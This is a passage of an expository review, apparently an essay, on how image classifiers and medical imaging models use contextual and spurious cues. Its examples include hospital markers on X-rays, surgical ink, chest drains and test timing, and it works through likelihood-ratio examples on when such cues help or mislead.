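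With only the rectangle, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Seeing the whole photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to about two thirds, but by only 1.1 for the largest. The background therefore helped people most when the object was hard to recognize on its own.

The background could also mislead people. When the researchers pasted an object into a photograph where it didn't belong, people did worse than with the rectangle alone. Moderately blurring the background did no harm, but replacing it with a texture that had similar low-level statistics removed the benefit. People were apparently using what the scene depicted.

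The scene also seems to affect perception itself, not just the final guess. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* describes brain-imaging studies of objects too degraded to recognise easily in isolation. When people saw them in a scene, activity in the visual cortex became more like the response to the intact object, starting at about 300 milliseconds.

Models that take both images and text behave similarly. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, covered objects with visual noise and asked several such models to name them. Under heavy noise, the models did better on objects that belonged in the scene if the rest of the picture stayed clear. For objects that did not belong, the models did worse under moderate noise when the rest of the picture was clear than when noise covered all of it.

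In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, failed to recognise a prominent train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field where there was none. They attribute such errors to a conflict between weak evidence from the object's own region and a strong expectation from the scene.

They then asked four models 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false reports. When they kept the pictures but asked about less expected objects that were present, or more expected ones that were absent, the scores fell to between 58 and 61. They chose the new questions so that the scene would suggest the wrong answer. The drop therefore shows how much a misleading scene can lower scores, but not how often scenes mislead. In ordinary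 photographs, the same expectations may help more often than they hurt.

### A cue that is enough by itself

People use context too, so researchers need a way to tell ordinary use from harmful use. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a spurious feature is harmful if it alone can make a model predict a class when the object is absent from the image. The idea comes from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which found image classifiers that labelled a bird feeder "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present. The classifiers gave the same label to pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" was an available label.

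An auditor can check this criterion with real photographs. For each of 100 cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures that show the cue without the object, and measured how well classifiers told them apart from real pictures of the class. *Spawrious* itself instead uses pictures of four dog breeds and changes the backgrounds that go with each breed between training and testing. Every picture is supposed to contain a dog, so the test never shows a background alone.

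The self-driving car at the crossing is a counterexample to the criterion. The pedestrian is out of view, so the neighbouring car's braking alone has to trigger the decision to stop. The criterion would classify this reliance on braking as harmful, although it is the best use of the cue.

Neuhaus and colleagues developed a correction that removes the contribution of spurious features from a classifier's output. It lowered one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 57.4% to 56.8%. Several of the new errors involved labels such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping had often cut the object out of the test picture and the classifier had been getting the label right from the surroundings. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the lost accuracy a good sign. It is for someone who wants pictures in which a puck is visible, but someone sorting sports photographs by event would probably prefer the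 uncorrected classifier.

One possible fix is to require that the object be absent from the scene, not just from the picture, so that a hidden pedestrian counts as present. But a driver who stops whenever a neighbouring car brakes at a crossing will sometimes stop for nobody. This is still sensible if there is a pedestrian often enough, because an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than hitting someone. A single picture of the cue alone doesn't show how often the cue is right or how harmful each kind of error is.

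### Objects that detectors miss

The criterion also overlooks mistakes in the other direction, where an unusual background makes a model miss an object that is there. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured these mistakes in five object detectors, which are programs that find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. In one experiment, they took photographs with a single labelled object and replaced the background with another natural scene. They measured how well an object $o$ fits a type of scene $p$ by normalised pointwise mutual information:

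$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log P(o,p)-\log\big(P(o)\,P(p)\big)}{-\log P(o,p)}$$

$P(o)$ is the share of images that contain the object, $P(p)$ is the share that show the scene, and $P(o,p)$ is the share that do both. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero if the object and scene occur together as often as expected by chance. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

On the new backgrounds, missed objects rose by 90–227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33–61%. The researchers chose backgrounds without detectable objects, which may explain some of the fall in false alarms. Still, an auditor who counted only false alarms would have concluded that the detectors had improved.

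In the least compatible fifth of the pairings, the share of objects for which a detector proposed any roughly matching box fell by 22.5%, but confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovered only some of the missed objects.

Surprisingly, the detectors did best on edited pictures when objects and scenes were moderately compatible. The same was true in unedited photographs, where they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about typical scenes, including lighting and scale, which a pasted object may violate. This explains the edited pictures better than the unedited ones, where typical scenes may simply contain more small or partly hidden objects.

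### A portable film in two hospitals

A hypothetical example shows how the same cue can be good evidence in one place and worthless in another. A portable film is a chest X-ray that staff take at the bedside, usually because the patient is too ill to go to the X-ray room, and it is recognisable from the image. In hospital A, 20% of patients have a certain disease. Staff take portable films of 60% of the sick patients and 15% of the healthy ones. For 1,000 patients, that gives:

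| Hospital A | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable film | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Ordinary film | 80 | 680 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Half of the patients with a portable film are sick. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the cue appears with the disease than without it, gives the same answer:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.15}=4,\qquad \frac{0.20}{0.80}\times 4=1$$

In hospital A, the probability of disease is 20% before considering the type of film. It rises to 50% if the film is not an ordinary one and falls to about 11% if it is. A model that uses the type of film there is therefore making a sound inference, even though the type of film is not a sign of the disease.

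In hospital B, 20% of patients also have the disease, but staff take only portable films. Sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have one, so a portable film has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of disease stays at 20%. A model trained in hospital A would still start from 50% for every patient.

The error remains when the model also uses evidence from the lungs. Suppose that a faint shadow is twice as common in sick patients as in healthy ones on any type of film. For a patient with a shadow on a portable film, the probability of disease is 67% in hospital A and 33% in hospital B, but the model would output 67% in both. If doctors treated every patient with a predicted probability above 50%, they would treat patients in hospital B who were twice as likely to be healthy as sick.

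The criterion in *Spawrious* suggests testing the model on a portable film with clear lungs. This test would not reveal the difference between the hospitals, because the model gives the same output for the same image in both. Ignoring the type of film everywhere would prevent the error in hospital B but lose useful evidence in hospital A.

The two-stage method of Ghosal and colleagues might not help either. A self-driving car's camera images can show that the car is at a crossing, but an X-ray may not reveal the hospital's policy on which patients get portable films. If it doesn't, no model can infer the policy from that image, and someone has to ask the hospital.

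Data from many patients can sometimes replace the missing information. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) investigates when predictions from stable cues can help a model safely use unstable cues in a new setting, without labelled cases from that setting. In hospital B, a good model that used only the lungs would classify about 20% of patients with portable films as sick, the same as among patients overall, so the model should ignore whether a film is portable.

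That estimate would need repeating, because hospital A could adopt hospital B's policy at any time. During an outbreak, for example, it might start X-raying every patient in bed to keep infections out of the corridors. The likelihood ratio would drop from 4 to 1 that day, but the model would still treat every portable film as evidence of disease.

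## Cues left by how medical images are made and collected

A chest X-ray in a training set reflects decisions by several people. A doctor decided that the patient needed an X-ray. A technician chose the machine, positioned the patient and put a marker in the frame. Perhaps years later, a researcher included the image in a collection. Any of these decisions can make a cue correlate with a disease.

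Surveys usually list such cues by the type of image. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, give rulers, skin tone and lighting as the shortcuts in pictures of skin lesions. But staff add the ruler, the patient brings the skin tone, and the lighting depends on the room and the camera. Sorting cues by the route through which they came to go with the label separates them:

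| Route | Example of a cue | Why it goes with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Marks added by staff | Ink around a mole | Doctors mark the moles that worry them |
| Scanner and site | The look of one hospital's films | That hospital has more sick patients |
| Selection of patients or images | Arrows on an X-ray from a journal | Sick and healthy cases come from different collections |
| Choice of view | A chest X-ray taken from the front | Staff use this view for patients who can't stand |
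| Patient traits | Signs of age in the bones | The disease is more common in old people |

### Ink on the skin

Surgeons mark skin lesions with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma-detecting neural network trained on more than 120,000 magnified pictures of skin and already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

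| Pictures | Harmless moles called melanoma (of 107) | Melanomas found (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 |
| With ink | 58 | 23 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 3 | 23 |

Each lesion was tested with and without ink, so differences between moles can't explain the extra false alarms. Heat maps also highlighted the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that many of the melanomas in the training pictures had markings.

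Cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than pictures that never had ink, so cropping did more than undo the ink's effect. Something else around the moles may also have caused false alarms, or the network may work better when the mole fills the frame.

The researchers marked every lesion, so the ink in their experiment contained no information about cancer. In an ordinary clinic it might contain a lot, because doctors are more likely to mark moles they find suspicious. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) raises this possibility even for a set of pictures showing only melanomas, where the more suspicious tumours might have been the ones outlined. A network that relies on ink would then be using the judgement of someone who examined the patient, and it would often be right.

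However, if the doctor consults the network for a second opinion, a network that relies on her ink will partly repeat the judgement she has already made. Chest drains cause a similar problem, because staff insert them after diagnosing a collapsed lung. The case for using the ink still holds when nobody needs an independent opinion, for example when a researcher sorts an archive of old photographs from clinics with the same marking habits.

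### The hospital in the picture

Marks can also identify where an image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the first two sources to detect pneumonia and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

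They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, about the same as networks trained on just one of the hospitals. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. Most sick patients in the combined test therefore came from Mount Sinai and most healthy ones from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, using no other information from the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

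The network could do something similar only if the hospital could be identified from the film. This was possible, since a separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the films from these two hospitals. Technicians place a metal token on the patient, and this second network's heat maps highlighted the token in the corner of the picture.

Those maps describe the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would probably not have helped much. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 squares and found that, in an average NIH film, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the squares differed subtly because the hospitals took, processed or compressed their images differently.

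Zech and colleagues also tested whether pneumonia networks use the hospital an image came from as a cue. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
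| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on films from the hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better on films from Indiana. It is less certain whether they did worse there, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone. Pooling the data may therefore have produced the best of the three networks, even though it inflated the score on films from the training hospitals.

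One argument for using the cue is that Mount Sinai's patients really were sicker. Most of its films were portable, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A doctor who worked at both would expect more pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and a network's probabilities must also be higher there to be sensible.

The difference in pneumonia rates justifies a different starting probability for each hospital, which the hospital could supply without any image. Knowing the hospital doesn't help decide which of two Mount Sinai patients has pneumonia. Part of the difference in rates also came from labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai films counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. A network that learned Mount Sinai's rate therefore learned partly about this labelling rule and partly about how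 common pneumonia was among its patients.

Training and using a network in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images.

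### Two collections joined together

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients but many older X-rays of other people. Several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice to find out what such detectors learn. Their positive films came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific papers, and their 112,120 negative films came from NIH. They also built a second dataset with positive and negative films from the same region of Spain. This seemed safer, but the negative films still came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups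 dated from different periods.

The COVID-19 detectors had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each detector on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, so roughly half of the advantage over guessing disappeared. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so it probably wasn't caused by the two datasets defining the disease differently.

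Oh and Jin discuss these detectors. Besides the lungs and the laterality markers, the heat maps highlighted arrows from the journal figures and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also explained the detectors by training image generators to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The generators changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign, but they often also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

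The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film to check whether the detectors relied on them. The negative film's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. On the positive film, the swap lowered the probability from nearly 100% to 98.8%, so the detector still had plenty of other evidence in that film, whether legitimate or spurious. These figures come from a single pair of films and may not be typical.

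Even these cues arguably carried real information. The NIH films date from 1992 to 2015, when nobody could have had COVID-19, so anything that reveals the age of a film is excellent evidence that the patient did not have it. Someone sorting an archive that spans thirty years could rightly use it. But a detector in a hospital is only used on new X-rays, where the cue has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Films from a single institution can also differ from one period to the next. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021 and 0.67 on a set that ran until January 2022. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the patients, the equipment or the disease had changed, or whether the first set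 was easier.

### From the front or from the back

In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands against the detector and the rays pass from back to front. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take the picture from front to back. The two views look different, partly because the heart appears larger in the front-to-back view.

DeGrave and colleagues found that their detectors also used the patient's position. In one negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive films. This change had no medical meaning, but it raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. The detector would still have called the film negative.

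A model's use of the X-ray view is easier to defend than its use of a marker. Like the portable film in hospital A, the view is good evidence wherever staff choose it based on the patient's condition and continue to do so.

In these datasets, though, the cue depended mainly on which collections the researchers had combined. In the Spanish data, DeGrave and colleagues report the front-to-back view in 58.1% of films in the positive collection and 4.7% in the negative one. In the other dataset, the view was less common in the collection that supplied the positive films (26%) than among the NIH films (40%). A detector that learned from the Spanish data to associate this view with COVID-19 would therefore have the association backwards on the other dataset.

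A detector that relies on a cue like this can also do well when tested in a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the view and the patient's sex, and these networks worked well on films from elsewhere. If the new hospital also tends to X-ray its COVID-19 patients from the front, the score of a detector that relies on the view will not drop. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of the disease account for only a minority of their detectors' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining score came from such cues.

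### How a hospital sorts its patients

An X-ray can reveal decisions that staff made before it was taken. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the images alone, they did better than chance at predicting each of the 19 other variables they tried. They identified the scanner model perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and could often tell whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79).

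A fracture model that used images had an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, reached 0.89. Hospitals send patients with a suspected fracture through different departments from patients with a long-standing ache, so these variables are good predictors of who has a fracture.

To find out how much of the image model's success came from such variables, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set. They paired each fracture film with a film without a fracture from a similar patient, and made the similarity stricter step by step:

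| What the paired films had in common | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also the hospital variables | 0.52 |

A model that detects fractures should pass the last test easily, because one image in each pair still shows a fracture, but this model did no better than guessing. Researchers sometimes match by age and sex, and if they had done so here, they would have missed the problem almost entirely.

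The result doesn't mean that all fracture detectors work this way. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 fracture films for training, and they shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels and then reduced it to ten numbers, which must have removed most of the detail of a hairline crack. They repeated the test on an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, which first locates the hip joint and then examines it at high resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching, although the Australian records had fewer variables to match on.

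Many of the variables are good evidence. A recent fall, for example, makes a fracture more likely, and any doctor would ask about one. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model working on its own can benefit from such information, even if no one knows the model uses it. They object when a radiologist combines the model's score with what she knows about the patient, because she may count the same fact twice.

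Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and a recent fall is four times as common among them as among the others. Knowing about the fall raises the probability of a fracture from 3% to 11%. If the model's output already reflects the fall through cues from the emergency department's scanner, and the radiologist then adjusts for the fall again, her estimate rises to 33%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Double counting could make every probability far too high while barely changing the ranking.

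Like the surgeon's ink, the order's priority records a doctor's suspicion. It could help a model decide which films a radiologist should read first, but it wouldn't help a radiologist who wants an independent reading.

### Beer, beans and knees

Patients' traits leave traces in an image even if staff treat everyone alike. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used this in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, where they trained small standard networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Economics (2024) reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of worn joints. The networks did surprisingly well, but the results can't be taken at face value because there is no medical reason to expect a knee to show what a person eats or drinks.

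The likely explanation is a chain of ordinary correlations. A knee X-ray can reveal a lot about a person's sex, age and weight, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink. The image can also reveal how and when staff took it. One of the researchers, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, said the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. If the clinics were in different regions, and people in one region ate more beans, the appearance of a clinic's X-rays would help predict diet.

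Some of these correlations are real and might last. Men may well keep drinking more beer than women, so a network that recognises a man's knee could predict beer drinking fairly reliably in a new group of patients. An insurer who only wanted to guess people's habits might be satisfied with this, and a test on new data might not reveal a problem.

The network's accuracy is not evidence that beer changes the knee joint, because the network would do just as well if beer had no effect on the body. This is obvious because the task is absurd. If the label had been a patient's risk of heart disease, the same kind of result could have passed for a medical discovery. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the researchers' warning that such effects are difficult to remove.

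A model's use of a patient trait is easier to defend when the trait affects the disease and the purpose is diagnosis. Older people break their hips more often, so a fracture model that detects age is using a real risk factor. It can still mislead a radiologist who also accounts for the patient's age, because age is then counted twice.

### Why position is a poor guide

Many attempts to remove shortcuts from medical models start from where the cue appears in the image, usually on the idea that a model for lung disease should use the lungs and ignore everything else. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) built this idea into training in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. They used DenseNet-121, the type of network Zech and DeGrave had used years earlier, to sort chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacity.

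During training, they computed a heat map for each film and compared it with an outline of the lungs. The network paid a penalty

$$L = \max(0,\ A_{\text{outside}} - A_{\text{inside}})$$

where $A_{\text{outside}}$ and $A_{\text{inside}}$ are the total heat outside and inside the lungs. The penalty is zero as soon as at least half of the heat lies inside. A second penalty discouraged the network from depending mostly on brightness, texture or shape alone. Together they raised the F1 score from 0.899 to 0.931.

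Despite the improvement, the network may still have used cues to where a film came from. The training and test films came from the same mixture of many hospitals and earlier datasets in different countries, so these cues would have helped in the test too. The researchers also enlarged the smaller classes with altered copies of films before dividing the data. Only 1,345 of the 5,000 viral pneumonia images were originals, so unless copies of the same film were kept together, some test images were near-duplicates of training images.

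A cue to the source can also lie inside the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative films, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two groups in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither separated them in three collections curated by medical professionals. Because blur affects the whole film, a detector that relied on sharpness could produce a heat map that lay entirely within the lungs.

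Newer models may be vulnerable to the same problem, since the CT and MRI models that Wesp and colleagues examined encode the type of scan.

The area outside the lungs can also contain good evidence, as the portable film does in hospital A. A cue's position is therefore a poor guide to whether a model should use it, but how the cue became linked to the disease suggests where it will stop working. Suppose a heat map highlights the letter R in the corner of an X-ray. If one hospital puts an identical R on every film, the letter can't help separate its sick patients from its healthy ones. If two hospitals use different letters and one has sicker patients, the letter helps predict disease by identifying the hospital, but it won't help at a third hospital. If all the sick patients came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another, the model's score on similar data is almost no evidence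 of whether it can detect the disease. The heat map could be the same in the last two cases, so the auditor would have to ask where the films came from.

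## Accurate cues that defeat the purpose of the model

Some cues predict a disease in almost every hospital. Doctors nearly everywhere treat a large collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the trapped air out. A drain on an X-ray is therefore good evidence of a collapsed lung. A model that relied on it could keep scoring well in a new hospital, and any radiologist would recognise the cue. But doctors mainly want such a model to find patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed, and those patients don't have a drain yet.

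### Patients who already have the treatment

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a public network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 gave little hint of the problem because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain.

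Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. The network therefore did worst on the untreated patients, who needed it most.

The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal by itself, so the cases without a drain may have been harder to see. Whatever the reason, the gap would make the network much less useful as an alarm than its overall score suggests.

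Testing a model at another hospital might not reveal the problem. Suppose the model finds 95% of collapsed lungs that have a chest drain and 50% of those that don't. If 80% have a drain, it finds 86% overall, and it will find 86% at any hospital with the same mix. But it will find only 50% among new arrivals in an emergency department, none of whom has a drain.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some NIH chest X-rays are labelled positive for a collapsed lung although the patient has already been treated. It therefore repeats its main test on another dataset, in which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung.

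A model that relies on drains would be fine for a hospital manager who wants to count the collapsed lungs the hospital treated last year, because the drains identify treated patients.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A treatment can also mislead a model without appearing in its input. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced human-readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

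Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A later account from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

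The records could show how often patients with asthma died under the care they received:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$$

To decide whom to send home, a doctor needs a different probability:

$$P(\text{death}(\text{home}) \mid \text{asthma})$$

Here $\text{death}(\text{home})$ means that the patient would die if sent home. The records contained little about this because hospitals rarely sent such patients home, so more records of the same kind would not have helped. The rule would have passed a test in any hospital that treated asthma the same way, but a hospital that followed it would have withdrawn the care that made the rule true.

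Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

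Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $x_j$ is one of 46 facts about the patient. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the last sum covers a few pairs of facts. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

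A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the data don't show by how much. Retraining the model without asthma might not remove the problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that dropping a feature can change the curves of correlated features, so wheezing, another of the 46 facts, could take over part of asthma's effect.

The original rule would suit a health service that wants to forecast next winter's pneumonia deaths and expects to treat patients as before. Under usual care, patients with asthma really are less likely to die.

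### A blood test at four in the morning

A doctor's suspicion can show up in the records before any diagnosis or treatment. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see how well laboratory tests predicted survival about three years later. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

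The likely reason is that doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is seriously ill. The time since the previous test had a similar effect. Among patients who had a normal result less than a day after their previous test, only 78.9% survived. Among those who hadn't had the test for at least a year, more than 95% survived even if the new result was abnormal.

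For each type of test, Agniel and colleagues compared a model that used the test's result with one that used its timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test). Both models also used the patient's age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 types of test where either one helped. The models were deliberately simple and each covered only one type of test, so the comparison doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than a full medical record.

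Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for patients who are getting worse without anyone noticing. A test ordered at 4 am shows that someone has noticed. If nobody is worried about a patient, there is no such test, so a model that relies on timing will tend to give that patient a low risk score. Doctors also can't help a patient live longer by delaying a blood test until the afternoon.

Timing can mislead biologists as well. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work found that part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

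Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could use such patterns to predict life expectancy. An insurer doesn't need a second opinion on the patient, so the prediction can rely on the doctor's judgement. But the insurer would have to update the model when hospitals change their routines. Developers of clinical models can at least measure how much their predictions rely on the doctor's judgement, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does for the pattern of blood tests.

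### Counting the same film twice

A doctor can count a cue twice even when it suits the model's task, as with the recent fall in the hip-fracture example. In hospital A, 20% of patients have the disease and a portable film has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the right probability of disease for a patient with a portable film is 50%.

Suppose the doctor knows that her patient was too ill to leave the bed and has already raised her estimate from 20% to 50%. The lungs on the film give no clear evidence either way, but the model also reports 50%, entirely because the film is portable. If she assumes that the model judged only the lungs, she will take its score as new evidence that multiplies the odds by four:

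$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times 4=1\ \ (50\%),\qquad 1\times 4=4\ \ (80\%)$$

The same mistake makes her too confident that patients with ordinary films are healthy:

| Film | Patients | Actually sick | Right probability | Probability after double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 240 | 120 | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 760 | 80 | 11% | 5% |

She would expect 192 sick patients in the first group and about 40 in the second. Her estimate and the model's were both right. If an explanation had shown her that the model used the type of film, she could have left the film type out of her own estimate and arrived at 50%.

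A model that double counts can still be useful. When Badgeley and colleagues simulated double counting for hip fractures, the combined estimate had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the patient's details alone. They suggest building models that take the image and the patient's details as separate inputs and show what each contributes. A doctor could then, for instance, adjust the contribution of menopause for a woman on hormone replacement therapy. But the image also reveals things like age, so the division between the two inputs' contributions would be somewhat arbitrary even if the total was right.

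### Detecting race is not the same as using it

Patient traits raise the same questions, but with race, the doctor usually can't see the cue. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.95 in other hospitals.

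The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted patients' race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference to the networks' performance. Some networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

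Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, and kept the other layers frozen. The resulting model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues to race and use them in their decisions.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The new last layer has its own weights, so it may combine the features differently from the original layer. Suppose a network computes two uncorrelated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal variance, and its disease score is $x_1+x_2$. If race corresponds to $x_1-x_2$, a new layer can predict race perfectly from the features, even though the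 disease score is uncorrelated with race.

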